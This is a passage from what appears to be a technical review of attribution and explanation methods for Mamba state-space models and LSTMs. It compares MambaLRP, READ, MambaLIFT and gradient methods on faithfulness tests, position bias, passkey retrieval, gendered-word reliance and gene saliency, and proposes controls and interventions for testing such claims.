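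Much of the gain over Gradient×Input comes from normalisation rather than from gates. On the largest Emotion model, holding the normalisation scale constant raises the score from −1.533 to 5.094, and the Mamba-specific repairs add only another 0.543. The normalisation repair accounts for 72% to 92% of the total improvement in the four 2.8-billion-parameter models and 54% in Vim-S. These shares depend on the order in which we add the repairs, because the repairs can interact, as the earlier ablation on Vim-S suggested. Still, someone who can make only one change to a Gradient×Input program for a Mamba language model should probably make it in the normalisation layers.

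The comparison has some weaknesses. The table has no confidence intervals, which matters where the gap is small, as on Emotion at 1.4 billion parameters (5.397 for MambaLRP against 5.199 for basic LRP). Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had to write their own language-model versions of the two attention-based methods because no code was available. Those methods also produce only non-negative scores, so they can't place evidence against the class at the bottom of the ranking. The paper specifies that masked pixels become zero but not what replaces a masked text token, so another team may not be able to reproduce the text results exactly.

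### Results for video

Trędowicz and colleagues tested READ against MambaLRP on VideoMamba-S. They ranked whole frames for the temporal score and patches within each frame for the spatial score, then replaced the selected frames or patches with the average of the clip. The third dataset, COIN, contains instructional videos. Layer-CAM, one of the baselines, combines an intermediate layer's activations with their gradients.

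| Method | Time: Something-Something | Time: Kinetics | Time: COIN | Space: Something-Something | Space: Kinetics | Space: COIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.025 | −0.024 | −0.018 | −0.031 | −0.029 | −0.032 |
| Centre | −0.010 | −0.010 | −0.003 | 0.101 | 0.053 | 0.009 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.095 | 0.049 | 0.063 | 0.281 | 0.241 | 0.209 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.138 | 0.205 | 0.236 | 0.250 |
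| MambaLRP | 0.184 | 0.139 | 0.253 | 0.451 | 0.536 | 0.564 |
| READ | 0.154 | 0.144 | 0.298 | 0.364 | 0.433 | 0.467 |

READ ranks frames better on COIN and slightly better on Kinetics-400. MambaLRP ranks patches better on all three datasets. It also does better when the patches from all frames are ranked together, and this holds for all three sizes of VideoMamba.

READ's small lead in temporal score on Kinetics-400 depends on post-processing. Without it, READ scores 0.128, below MambaLRP's 0.139. On Something-Something v2, the same post-processing lowers READ's temporal score from 0.174 to 0.154. Trędowicz and colleagues compared post-processing settings on 2,000 clips per dataset. The chosen setting's scores match those in the main table, so the main results apparently come from the same clips. This overlap could favour READ, although the chosen setting was not the best on most measures.

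The paper's statistical test found no significant difference between the two methods' average ranks across 54 settings, which also include smaller and larger models and the removal protocol. Trędowicz and colleagues point out that these settings are not independent, because many use the same clips. They did find differences between the methods when they compared scores clip by clip for VideoMamba-S. The average ranks are therefore a poor summary of results in which MambaLRP consistently leads in space.

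In a more practical test, they kept only the highest-ranked frames, replaced the others with the average of the clip, and measured how often the model predicted the true class. Frames chosen by either method gave higher accuracy than evenly spaced ones. On COIN, accuracy with a moderate number of frames could exceed accuracy on the full clip, so some of the replaced frames had been misleading the model. A test based on the true class therefore measures how well a method finds helpful evidence as well as evidence the model used.

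Another way to test the scores is to randomise the model's weights and check that the scores change, since they should depend on what the model learned. After Trędowicz and colleagues randomised all the weights of VideoMamba-S, the new maps on Something-Something v2 had an absolute correlation with the originals of 0.05 for MambaLRP, 0.06 for READ and 0.01 for Integrated Gradients. These correlations are all close to zero, so all three methods pass. Integrated Gradients has the lowest correlation even though its rankings are much less faithful, so this check can rule out a bad method but can't identify the best one.

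### Results for VMamba and the effect of the replacement

Kakati and Puhan's comparison of MambaLIFT with MambaLRP has the most careful statistics of the three. They tuned both methods on 1,000 ImageNet images and tested them on 1,000 others. They also decided in advance that the main test would replace pixels with the mean colour of the training images. The table gives ΔA^F for VMamba-T and the larger VMamba-B.

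| Method | VMamba-T | VMamba-B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.010 | 0.013 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.117 | −0.060 |
| Integrated Gradients, mean-colour baseline | 0.420 | 0.488 |
| Basic LRP | 0.944 | 0.878 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.359 | 1.068 |
| Integrated Gradients, four noise baselines | 2.539 | 2.684 |
| MambaLRP | 3.876 | 3.716 |
| MambaLIFT | 4.160 | 3.810 |

MambaLIFT leads MambaLRP by 0.28 on VMamba-T (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35) and by 0.09 on VMamba-B (0.03 to 0.16). On VMamba-B, the advantage comes entirely from the most relevant pixels. Replacing MambaLIFT's top pixels lowers the logit faster than replacing MambaLRP's, but MambaLRP is slightly better at identifying pixels the model doesn't need.

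The lead mostly disappears when blurred pixels replace the originals. The interval for the difference is 0.00 to 0.12 on VMamba-T and −0.03 to 0.09 on VMamba-B. By criteria that Kakati and Puhan set beforehand, MambaLIFT is no worse than MambaLRP on the first model and equivalent to it on the second. Both tests used the same attribution maps, so the replacement alone changed the conclusion. Kakati and Puhan had also tuned both methods with mean-colour replacement, so the blurred test is a better guide to how the methods would compare under other conditions.

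With mean-colour replacement, Integrated Gradients does about six times as well with noise baselines as with the mean-colour baseline. The results therefore don't support the idea that a reference-based method does best when its reference matches the replacement. The weak scores of Integrated Gradients on the Mamba language models may also partly reflect the choice of baseline.

MambaLIFT assigns relevance to the selection parameters and MambaLRP doesn't, so comparing them helps test whether gates should receive relevance. With the best settings, MambaLRP scored 3.848 on the images that Kakati and Puhan used for tuning. MambaLIFT scored 4.098 with four noise references, but only 3.831 with the mean colour as the reference and 3.745 with a blurred image. All three versions assign relevance to the selection parameters, so doing this is not enough to outperform MambaLRP. The rule for convolutions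 had a much larger effect. Moving from the basic rule to the best γ added 1.3 points to MambaLIFT's score with noise references, and even more to MambaLRP's.

### How far to trust these results

Each of the three comparisons comes from a team that introduced one of the methods compared. These teams know how to tune their own method and often run the others with default settings, so results that favour a rival are more convincing. Trędowicz and colleagues found that MambaLRP ranked patches better than READ and far better than Integrated Gradients. Kakati and Puhan also found it far better than Integrated Gradients. MambaLRP's advantage over gradient methods has thus held up in two outside tests, although both used vision models. The evidence for text classifiers comes from the original paper.

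A more basic problem is that the test measures the effect of removing tokens, which not every method is meant to capture. In the two-token recurrence from earlier sections, removing the first token lowers the output from 1.0 to 0.8, and removing the second changes nothing. MambaLRP's scan rule scores the tokens by their content in the final state, 0.2 and 0.8, so it ranks the second token first. The area is 0.75 for most-relevant-first and 0.65 for least-relevant-first, so ΔA^F is −0.1. Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input both rank the first token higher and get +0.1.

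A method that traces content accurately can therefore score below random on a text where one token overwrites another. MambaLRP's high averages suggest that such texts are uncommon in the datasets tested, or that their effects are small. They don't show that MambaLRP handles these texts well. Running the test separately on texts that contain negation or corrections would show how the method scores on them.

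A good ΔA^F also does not show that the scores add up correctly. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the ranking unchanged but makes the total ten times too large. Giving every token an equal share of the logit conserves relevance perfectly but gives no ranking. When READ projects each block's contribution directly onto the class weights, the contributions add up exactly to the logit, apart from the classifier's bias. Using the gradient of the logit at the final state instead recovers only 24% to 35% of that total but ranks patches better, with a spatial score of 0.420 against 0.396 on Kinetics-400.

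Finally, the altered inputs are unlike anything in the training data. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that when a tester substitutes zero vectors or random tokens, the change in output reflects how the model extrapolates to unfamiliar inputs rather than what the original token did. The subtraction LSTM in an earlier section had this problem, because a pair of zeros changed its gates in a way no real input did. Averaging over two deletion orders reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since both orders produce heavily altered inputs.

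### Benchmarks from outside

A shared benchmark could address the problem of teams testing their own methods. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), from 2025, keeps its official test set secret and ranks entries on a public leaderboard. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) describe its design and use it to compare methods including Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients and AttnLRP. MIB's four models, GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, are all transformers, so its results can't settle how to treat a gate in a recurrence. The time-series benchmark of Ismail and colleagues included LSTMs but not LRP.

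MIB also attributes the output to internal parts of the network, such as attention heads, rather than only to input tokens. Its way of replacing them is still useful. Each prompt comes with a second prompt that has a different correct answer. The tester keeps the k highest-ranked components at their original values and gives all the others the values they have on the second prompt. With D as the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the other answer, the faithfulness of the top k components is

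```
Faith(k) = (D(k) − D(0)) / (D(all) − D(0))
```

The result is 0 if keeping these components restores none of the original preference and 1 if it restores all of it. The replacement values come from a real prompt, so they are less artificial than zeros, although combining parts of two runs can still create unusual states. The same idea would work for tokens in a Mamba model, where the tester could swap in tokens from a second text of the same length. This keeps the number of steps fixed and uses only real embeddings.

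Summarising such a curve by its area has drawbacks. Arora and colleagues note that a random ordering scores about 0.25 on MIB's main measure because faithfulness reaches 1 when the set includes every component. Most of the area also comes from large sets, whereas a good explanation should use a small one. ΔA^F has a similar weakness, since it gives the order of the middle tokens as much weight as the order of the top 10%, which a reader is likely to look at.

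Arora and colleagues' own method learns a ranking by directly optimising how well the top components preserve the output. It averages 5.6 on the official leaderboard, against 1.95 for the runner-up. This is a large improvement on the stated task, but the method has an advantage over methods that were not trained on almost the same objective as the test. Arora and colleagues defend direct optimisation by citing a 2024 theorem by Bilodeau and others. According to the theorem, a method whose scores are complete (they sum to the output difference) and linear (the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the scores) can fail to beat random guessing at predicting how a model responds to local changes. Integrated Gradients has both properties, so its scores are not guaranteed to be faithful in general just because they sum to the correct total.

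### Faithfulness as agreement with interventions

Madsen and colleagues propose a stricter definition than a good ranking. It starts by naming a family of interventions, such as replacing any one token with a mask, and a tolerance ξ. An attribution is faithful for that family if it meets two conditions. The first is agreement, which means that the scores predict the change in the logit to within the tolerance:

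```
| observed change − change predicted from the scores | ≤ ξ
```

The second is validity, which means that training has prepared the model for the altered inputs. Gradients can fail on agreement because they describe only very small changes. Occlusion with a zero vector can fail on validity, even though its scores match the effects of single removals by construction.

The two-token example shows how hard the agreement condition is to satisfy. The table compares each method's predicted drop in output with the actual drop.

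| Tokens removed | Actual drop | Occlusion | Scan rule | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Both | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Every method gets at least one row wrong because no pair of scores can match all three. The first two rows require scores of 0.2 and 0, but the third requires the scores to sum to 1.0. The 0.8 difference is the size of the interaction that the forget gate creates. The best compromise, with scores of 0.47 and 0.27, is off by 0.27 in every row. If gates create strong interactions, one number per token can be faithful only for a limited set of interventions, so the tester has to choose which ones matter. Occlusion is the natural choice for single removals. For removing everything at once, any method whose scores sum to the output works, provided the output is zero without the tokens.

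The definition also applies to internal mechanisms. Kakati and Puhan reset the selection parameters of one block at a time and found that the relevance MambaLIFT had assigned to them hardly predicted the effect on the logit. MambaLIFT can therefore rank pixels well but fail the agreement condition when it divides relevance among mechanisms. A claim that a method is faithful should state whether it concerns tokens or mechanisms, and which interventions were used to test it.

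Meeting the validity condition usually means changing the training. Madsen and colleagues trained their language model, Steerling-8B, to reconstruct masked words, so masked inputs resemble its training data. Their definition suits this model, which uses attention rather than a recurrence. Mamba language models are trained to predict the next token, normally without masks. A team fine-tuning a Mamba classifier anyway could mask random tokens during that training and then use the same mask in the perturbation test. The test inputs would then be more like the training data, but the scores would explain this classifier and not one trained without masks.

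## Reading the scores, position bias and what they have shown

A method can rank inputs well on average and still give higher scores to certain positions regardless of what they contain. Before drawing a conclusion from where the high scores fall, we need to know where they usually fall for that method.

### The first frame of a video

Trędowicz and colleagues counted how often the first frame of a clip got the highest score. The table shows their results for VideoMamba-S on 300 clips per dataset. The chance rate is one divided by the number of frames.

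| Dataset | Chance | Layer-CAM | Integrated Gradients | MambaLRP | READ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something-Something v2 | 6.2% | 89.3% | 10.7% | 35.7% | 6.7% |
| Kinetics-400 | 6.2% | 86.7% | 14.7% | 67.0% | 28.0% |
| COIN | 3.1% | 71.7% | 9.0% | 12.7% | 3.7% |

The likely cause is the order in which the model scans the video. The classifier reads the class token, which comes last in the backward scan, immediately after the first frame. The first frame's content therefore has the fewest steps in which to decay. With 16 frames of 196 patches each, content from the last frame passes through 2,940 more steps than content from the first. If each step keeps 99.9% of the state, about 5% as much remains of the last frame's content as of the first's.

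READ splits the class token's state into contributions from each patch and reduces this bias in two ways. First, its scores are signed, so the large contributions near the class token can cancel. Second, for ranking frames, it estimates how much each position could contribute, ignoring content and signs, and divides a frame's average score by the square root of this estimate. A frame whose estimate is four times another's therefore needs twice the average score to rank equally.

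Trędowicz and colleagues also tested the methods on 40 clips of pure noise. On Something-Something v2, the correlation between a frame's score and its position was −0.72 for MambaLRP and 0.07 for READ. On Kinetics-400, the correlations were −0.51 and −0.29. They take this as evidence that the methods are biased, but the bias could come from the model itself. If decay makes the network depend more on the first frame, an accurate method should give that frame a higher score even on noise.

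The faithfulness results suggest that some of the preference for the first frame comes from the model. On Something-Something v2, MambaLRP had a much stronger first-frame bias than READ, yet it ranked frames better. On all three datasets, Integrated Gradients had less first-frame bias than MambaLRP but ranked frames worse. To test whether the preference comes from the model or the attribution method, we could replace one frame at a time and average the drop in the logit for each position over many clips. If the drops are about equal across positions, the bias comes from the method.

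### Finding a step in an instructional video

COIN's annotations give the start and end of each step in a procedure, so they provide a test of localisation in time. Trędowicz and colleagues checked whether the highest-scoring frame fell inside the annotated step, and what share of the positive scores fell inside it. They used 300 clips and three sizes of VideoMamba.

| Method | Top frame in step: tiny | Small | Medium | Share of positive scores in step: small |
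|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.3% | 44.3% | 52.0% | 50.0% |
| Centre | 7.3% | 7.3% | 7.3% | – |
| Layer-CAM | 37.0% | 17.7% | 20.3% | 34.4% |
| Integrated Gradients | 47.0% | 46.0% | 48.7% | 50.2% |
| MambaLRP | 50.3% | 47.3% | 47.0% | 55.0% |
| READ | 59.3% | 53.3% | 58.3% | 59.5% |

The steps cover about half of the frames, so chance is about 50%. With 300 clips, the standard error is about 3 percentage points. READ's top frame is therefore clearly better than chance for two model sizes but not for the small one. MambaLRP's top frame is no better than chance, although its positive scores as a whole favour the step slightly.

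The Centre control shows how strongly position affects this test. It gives every frame the same score, so its top frame is presumably the first one, which is rarely part of the step. With the small model, Layer-CAM scored the first frame highest in 71.7% of COIN clips. If its top frame in the other clips were random, it would fall inside the step in about 19% of all clips, close to the observed 17.7%. First-frame bias is therefore enough to explain Layer-CAM's poor result.

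A high score on this test doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful, because the annotations mark where people locate the action, which may differ from the evidence the model uses. For example, a model might recognise "open a champagne bottle" from a bottle standing on a table before the annotated step begins.

### Does Mamba use distant text?

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used MambaLRP to study how far back in its input Mamba-130M finds information. They asked it to summarize 127 HotpotQA inputs of up to 8,192 tokens. For each of the ten tokens it generated, they recorded the positions of the ten most relevant earlier tokens. Most were close to the end of the input, but some were spread throughout it. In one example, the model gave an album's release date as 1972, and MambaLRP highlighted dates much earlier in the input.

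A bias towards recent tokens can't explain high scores thousands of tokens back. But a top ten always contains ten tokens, however low their scores. In a text of 8,000 tokens, a random ranking would put about 75% of its top ten more than 2,000 tokens from the end. Distant tokens in the top ten are therefore weak evidence without their scores and a random control. High scores at the start of the text could also reflect the concentration on the first token that Nguyen and colleagues found in Falcon-Mamba.

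The comparison with transformers illustrates the problem. Llama-2 spread its relevance more evenly over the text than either Mamba or Llama-3. But Llama-2 was trained with a context of 4,096 tokens, and its output became repetitive nonsense on longer inputs. Many of its relevant tokens were line breaks or markers for the start of a text. Llama-3 used more information from the middle distance than Mamba, although both favoured the end. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues conclude that Mamba does use long-range information and that transformers can too. The models differ too much in size (130 million parameters for Mamba, 8 billion for Llama-3) and training for these results to show how the architectures compare.

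What the scores show about a model's memory also depends on what it generates. For one input of about 4,000 tokens, Mamba began its summary with "The following is a summary of the history of the". It could have written these words without using the input at all, so the positions of the ten highest-scoring input tokens for them are weak evidence about its memory.

Other work gives reason to doubt that Mamba generally remembers text this far back. Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues (2024), in *DeciMamba*, trained Mamba-130M to retrieve a passkey from texts of about 2,000 tokens. On texts of 16,000 tokens, the hidden attention weights from the first tokens to the last positions almost vanished. In separate 80-million-parameter models, the average distance covered by these weights grew with text length but fell sharply as a share of it. *LongMamba* (2025) also found that channels covering the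 whole training length failed to reach across 16,000 tokens. According to *Probing Length Generalization in Mamba via Image Reconstruction* (2026), the causes of such failures remain unclear.

These studies measured weights and decay factors, so Mamba may still have retrieved the date in the album example. The direct test is to replace the highlighted dates with other years and measure how far the logit for "1972" falls. Replacing unhighlighted tokens at similar distances would be a control. If only the first replacement has a large effect, we can conclude that this prediction depended on distant text. A claim about Mamba's memory in general would need the same result on many inputs.

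### The right passkey from the wrong sentence

A needle-in-a-haystack test is easier to interpret because the experimenter knows where the correct evidence is. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues hid a passkey among repeated filler sentences and prompted a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba to complete "The passkey is". They placed the passkey at eleven depths in texts of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. The model had been fine-tuned on texts of 2,048 tokens.

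Explanation-based retrieval accuracy compares the positions of the K most relevant tokens with the position of the passkey. It was introduced with K = 2 because the most relevant token was usually the one immediately before the generated token, and the evidence for the passkey usually came second. This choice adjusts for position bias and was made after looking at the explanations. Excluding the preceding token and using K = 1 would make the adjustment explicit.

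The passkey sentences in the published example contain about 17 tokens. Two tokens picked at random would include at least one of these about 2% of the time in a 2,048-token text and 7% of the time in a 512-token text. Hits near the end of the text are weaker evidence, since a method that always favours recent tokens would also find the passkey there.

In the published example, the text contained both the passkey 6300 and the sentence "Pass the key to room 6300". The model gave the correct passkey, which would count as a success under ordinary retrieval accuracy, but MambaLRP assigned the relevance for the second part, "300", to the room number.

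The scores suggest that the model copied from the wrong sentence, but an error in MambaLRP could produce the same scores. Changing only the room number to 6400 would help distinguish these explanations. If the model then produces "400", it was using the room number, but if it still produces "300", the passkey sentences were enough to determine the answer. We should also explain the prediction of "6", the first part of the number, since the model may have taken it from the correct sentence and the rest from the wrong one.

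### Gendered words in biographies

Attribution scores can also help detect unwanted influences on a classifier. In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) prepared the Medical BIOS dataset and measured how often gendered words were among the most relevant words for each occupation. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues repeated this for Mamba, using the five highest-scoring tokens in each biography.

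| Model | Gendered words, nurse | Gendered words, surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1.4B | 4.2% | 0.1% |
| Mamba-130M | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| RoBERTa (base) | 6% | 1% |
| T5 (base) | 11% | 10% |
| GPT-2 (base) | 24% | 14% |

For Mamba-130M, all the gendered words in the nurse explanations were female. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues conclude that both Mamba models depend less on gendered words than the three transformers do, and that the larger Mamba model is less biased than the smaller one. However, Mamba-130M and RoBERTa have the same rounded figures, and two models are too few to establish a trend with size.

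The table also lacks a baseline. If words such as "she" and "her" made up 6% of the tokens in nurses' biographies, choosing five tokens at random would give about the same result as Mamba-130M. The result may also depend on how the tokenizer splits words. In one biography, Mamba's tokenizer splits "NURSE PRACTITIONER" into seven pieces, which could fill the top five and exclude any pronoun. Eberle and colleagues avoided this in their analysis by giving each word the score of its highest-scoring piece.

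The scores therefore show that female words are sometimes among the strongest evidence for "nurse". They don't measure how much the model depends on gender, which could also affect the prediction through first names or through tokens that only change the scan's coefficients. Swapping the pronouns and names in each biography and measuring the change in the nurse logit minus the surgeon logit would test this directly.

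The human annotations that Eberle and colleagues collected for 100 biographies can't replace that test, because annotators may mark only medical terms even if the model relies on "she".

### Negation in an LSTM

Arras and colleagues used signal-take-all to study how their sentiment LSTM combines words. They built short phrases from lists of negations, amplifiers and sentiment words, then averaged the scores for the predicted class. In the table, "not", "very", "good" and "bad" each stand for a group of similar words.

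| Phrase | Predicted class | Mean scores, in word order | Phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| not good | negative | 2.5, −1.4 | 213 |
| very good | very positive | 1.1, 4.5 | 347 |
| very bad | very negative | 0.8, 4.3 | 173 |
| not very good | negative | 2.74, −0.34, −2.00 | 1,745 |

In "not good", the word "not" supports the negative class and "good" counts against it. Signal-take-all assigns no relevance for changing a gate, so the score of 2.5 for "not" must come from content it added to the network. "Not" may also change how much of "good" the network keeps, but these scores can't measure that. Comparing runs with free and fixed gates would show whether it does.

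These averages cover only cases where the negation worked, so they don't show that the LSTM handles negation correctly in general. Of the first set of negated positive phrases, the LSTM classified 60% as negative, 26% as neutral and 14% as positive. Arras and colleagues kept only the five negations that produced a negative prediction at least 40% of the time, and then only the phrases classified as negative. They left out negated negative words because the LSTM classified 99% of those phrases as negative or very negative.

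Arras and colleagues analyse the LSTM's mistakes by combining scores with small changes to the text. The model misclassified "it never fails to engage us", and judging by the scores, "never" had no effect. Yet the model did respond to "never" in "never engages us". They suspect that the strong sentiment of "fails" outweighed the negation. The LSTM also took account of the negation in "neither a must-see film" but classified "never a must-see film" as very positive. The effect of "never" depends on its context, which the averages do not show.

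### Gradient saliency and cancer genes

Treating saliency as a measure of usefulness can mislead researchers, as a study of gene expression shows. Balan and Feng (2026), in *Mamba-SSM with LLM Reasoning for Feature Selection*, trained a single Mamba block to distinguish breast tumours from normal tissue, using the 5,000 genes whose expression varied most. They ranked the genes by the absolute gradient of the loss, averaged over tumour samples, and trained new classifiers on subsets of these genes. The AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random tumour sample higher than a random normal one.

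| Genes used | Number | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Highest variance | 5,000 | 0.903 |
| Highest saliency | 50 | 0.832 |
| Selected from those 50 by a language model | 17 | 0.927 |

Balan and Feng blame confounders, such as muscle and immune genes that vary with the mix of tissue in a sample. That is possible, but the comparison also changes the number of genes by a factor of 100. Repeating it with fifty random genes and with the fifty highest-variance genes would show whether saliency selected badly or fifty genes were too few. Using seventeen random genes from the saliency list would test whether the language model's choices mattered.

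The results come from one split and one random seed. The test set probably contains only about 23 normal samples, so an AUC near 0.9 has a standard error of roughly 0.02 to 0.03. The gap between 0.903 and 0.927 could therefore be due to chance.

The saliency formula also makes the ranking mostly reflect tumours the model was unsure about or got wrong. For a tumour sample, the gradient of the usual classification loss is the gradient of the logit multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the predicted tumour probability. If the logit gradients are equal, a sample with p = 0.5 counts 50 times as much as one with p = 0.99. The formula's absolute values also hide whether a gene supports or opposes the tumour class.

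A gene's position may also affect its score. The model applies the same embedding to every gene's expression value, so it can distinguish genes only by their place in the sequence. It then averages the outputs at all positions. The first gene can influence all 5,000 outputs, but the last can influence only its own. Retraining with the genes in a different order would show whether the top 50 depend on the order used.

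Even a perfect explanation of the original model might not identify the best 50 genes for a new model, because the original model could combine small contributions from thousands of genes. To test the explanation itself, we should keep the original model and replace the values of the top 50 genes with those from other samples. If this changes the output more than replacing 50 random genes does, it would show that the model uses the top 50, though not that they cause cancer.

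### What to report with the scores

An explanation should specify the class and the quantity it explains. On Something-Something v2, MambaLRP's maps for the predicted class and the runner-up had a correlation of 0.70, so a large part of each map doesn't explain why the model preferred one class to the other. Explaining the difference between the two classes' logits addresses that question directly. Whether one explains a single logit or the difference matters less in some tasks. For RoBERTa on two sentiment datasets, Eberle and colleagues found a correlation above 0.99 between the two sets of scores.

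To reproduce a method's scores, a reader needs to know its name, the rules for products and normalisation layers, the stabiliser or γ, any reference input, and how pieces of words were combined. For example, a rule that assigns relevance to gates could give "not" in "not good" a different score from a rule that doesn't.

For each input, we should report the sum of the scores next to the logit, along with the relevance that the biases absorbed. An average over a dataset can hide large errors, as Kakati and Puhan found for MambaLRP on VMamba. If the unexplained gap is larger than the scores we are discussing, we shouldn't describe those scores as shares of the output.

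Any analysis of a relevance ranking, whether it counts distant tokens, gendered words or useful genes, should be repeated unchanged on a random ranking and on one based only on position. Causal claims also need to be tested by intervention, particularly claims about gates or selection parameters, since Kakati and Puhan found that relevance hardly predicted the effect of resetting them.

For the passkey example, this means reporting the logit for "300", the score of each of the three places where "300" appears, and the sum of all scores. It also means reporting how the logit changes when only the room number changes and when only the passkey changes.
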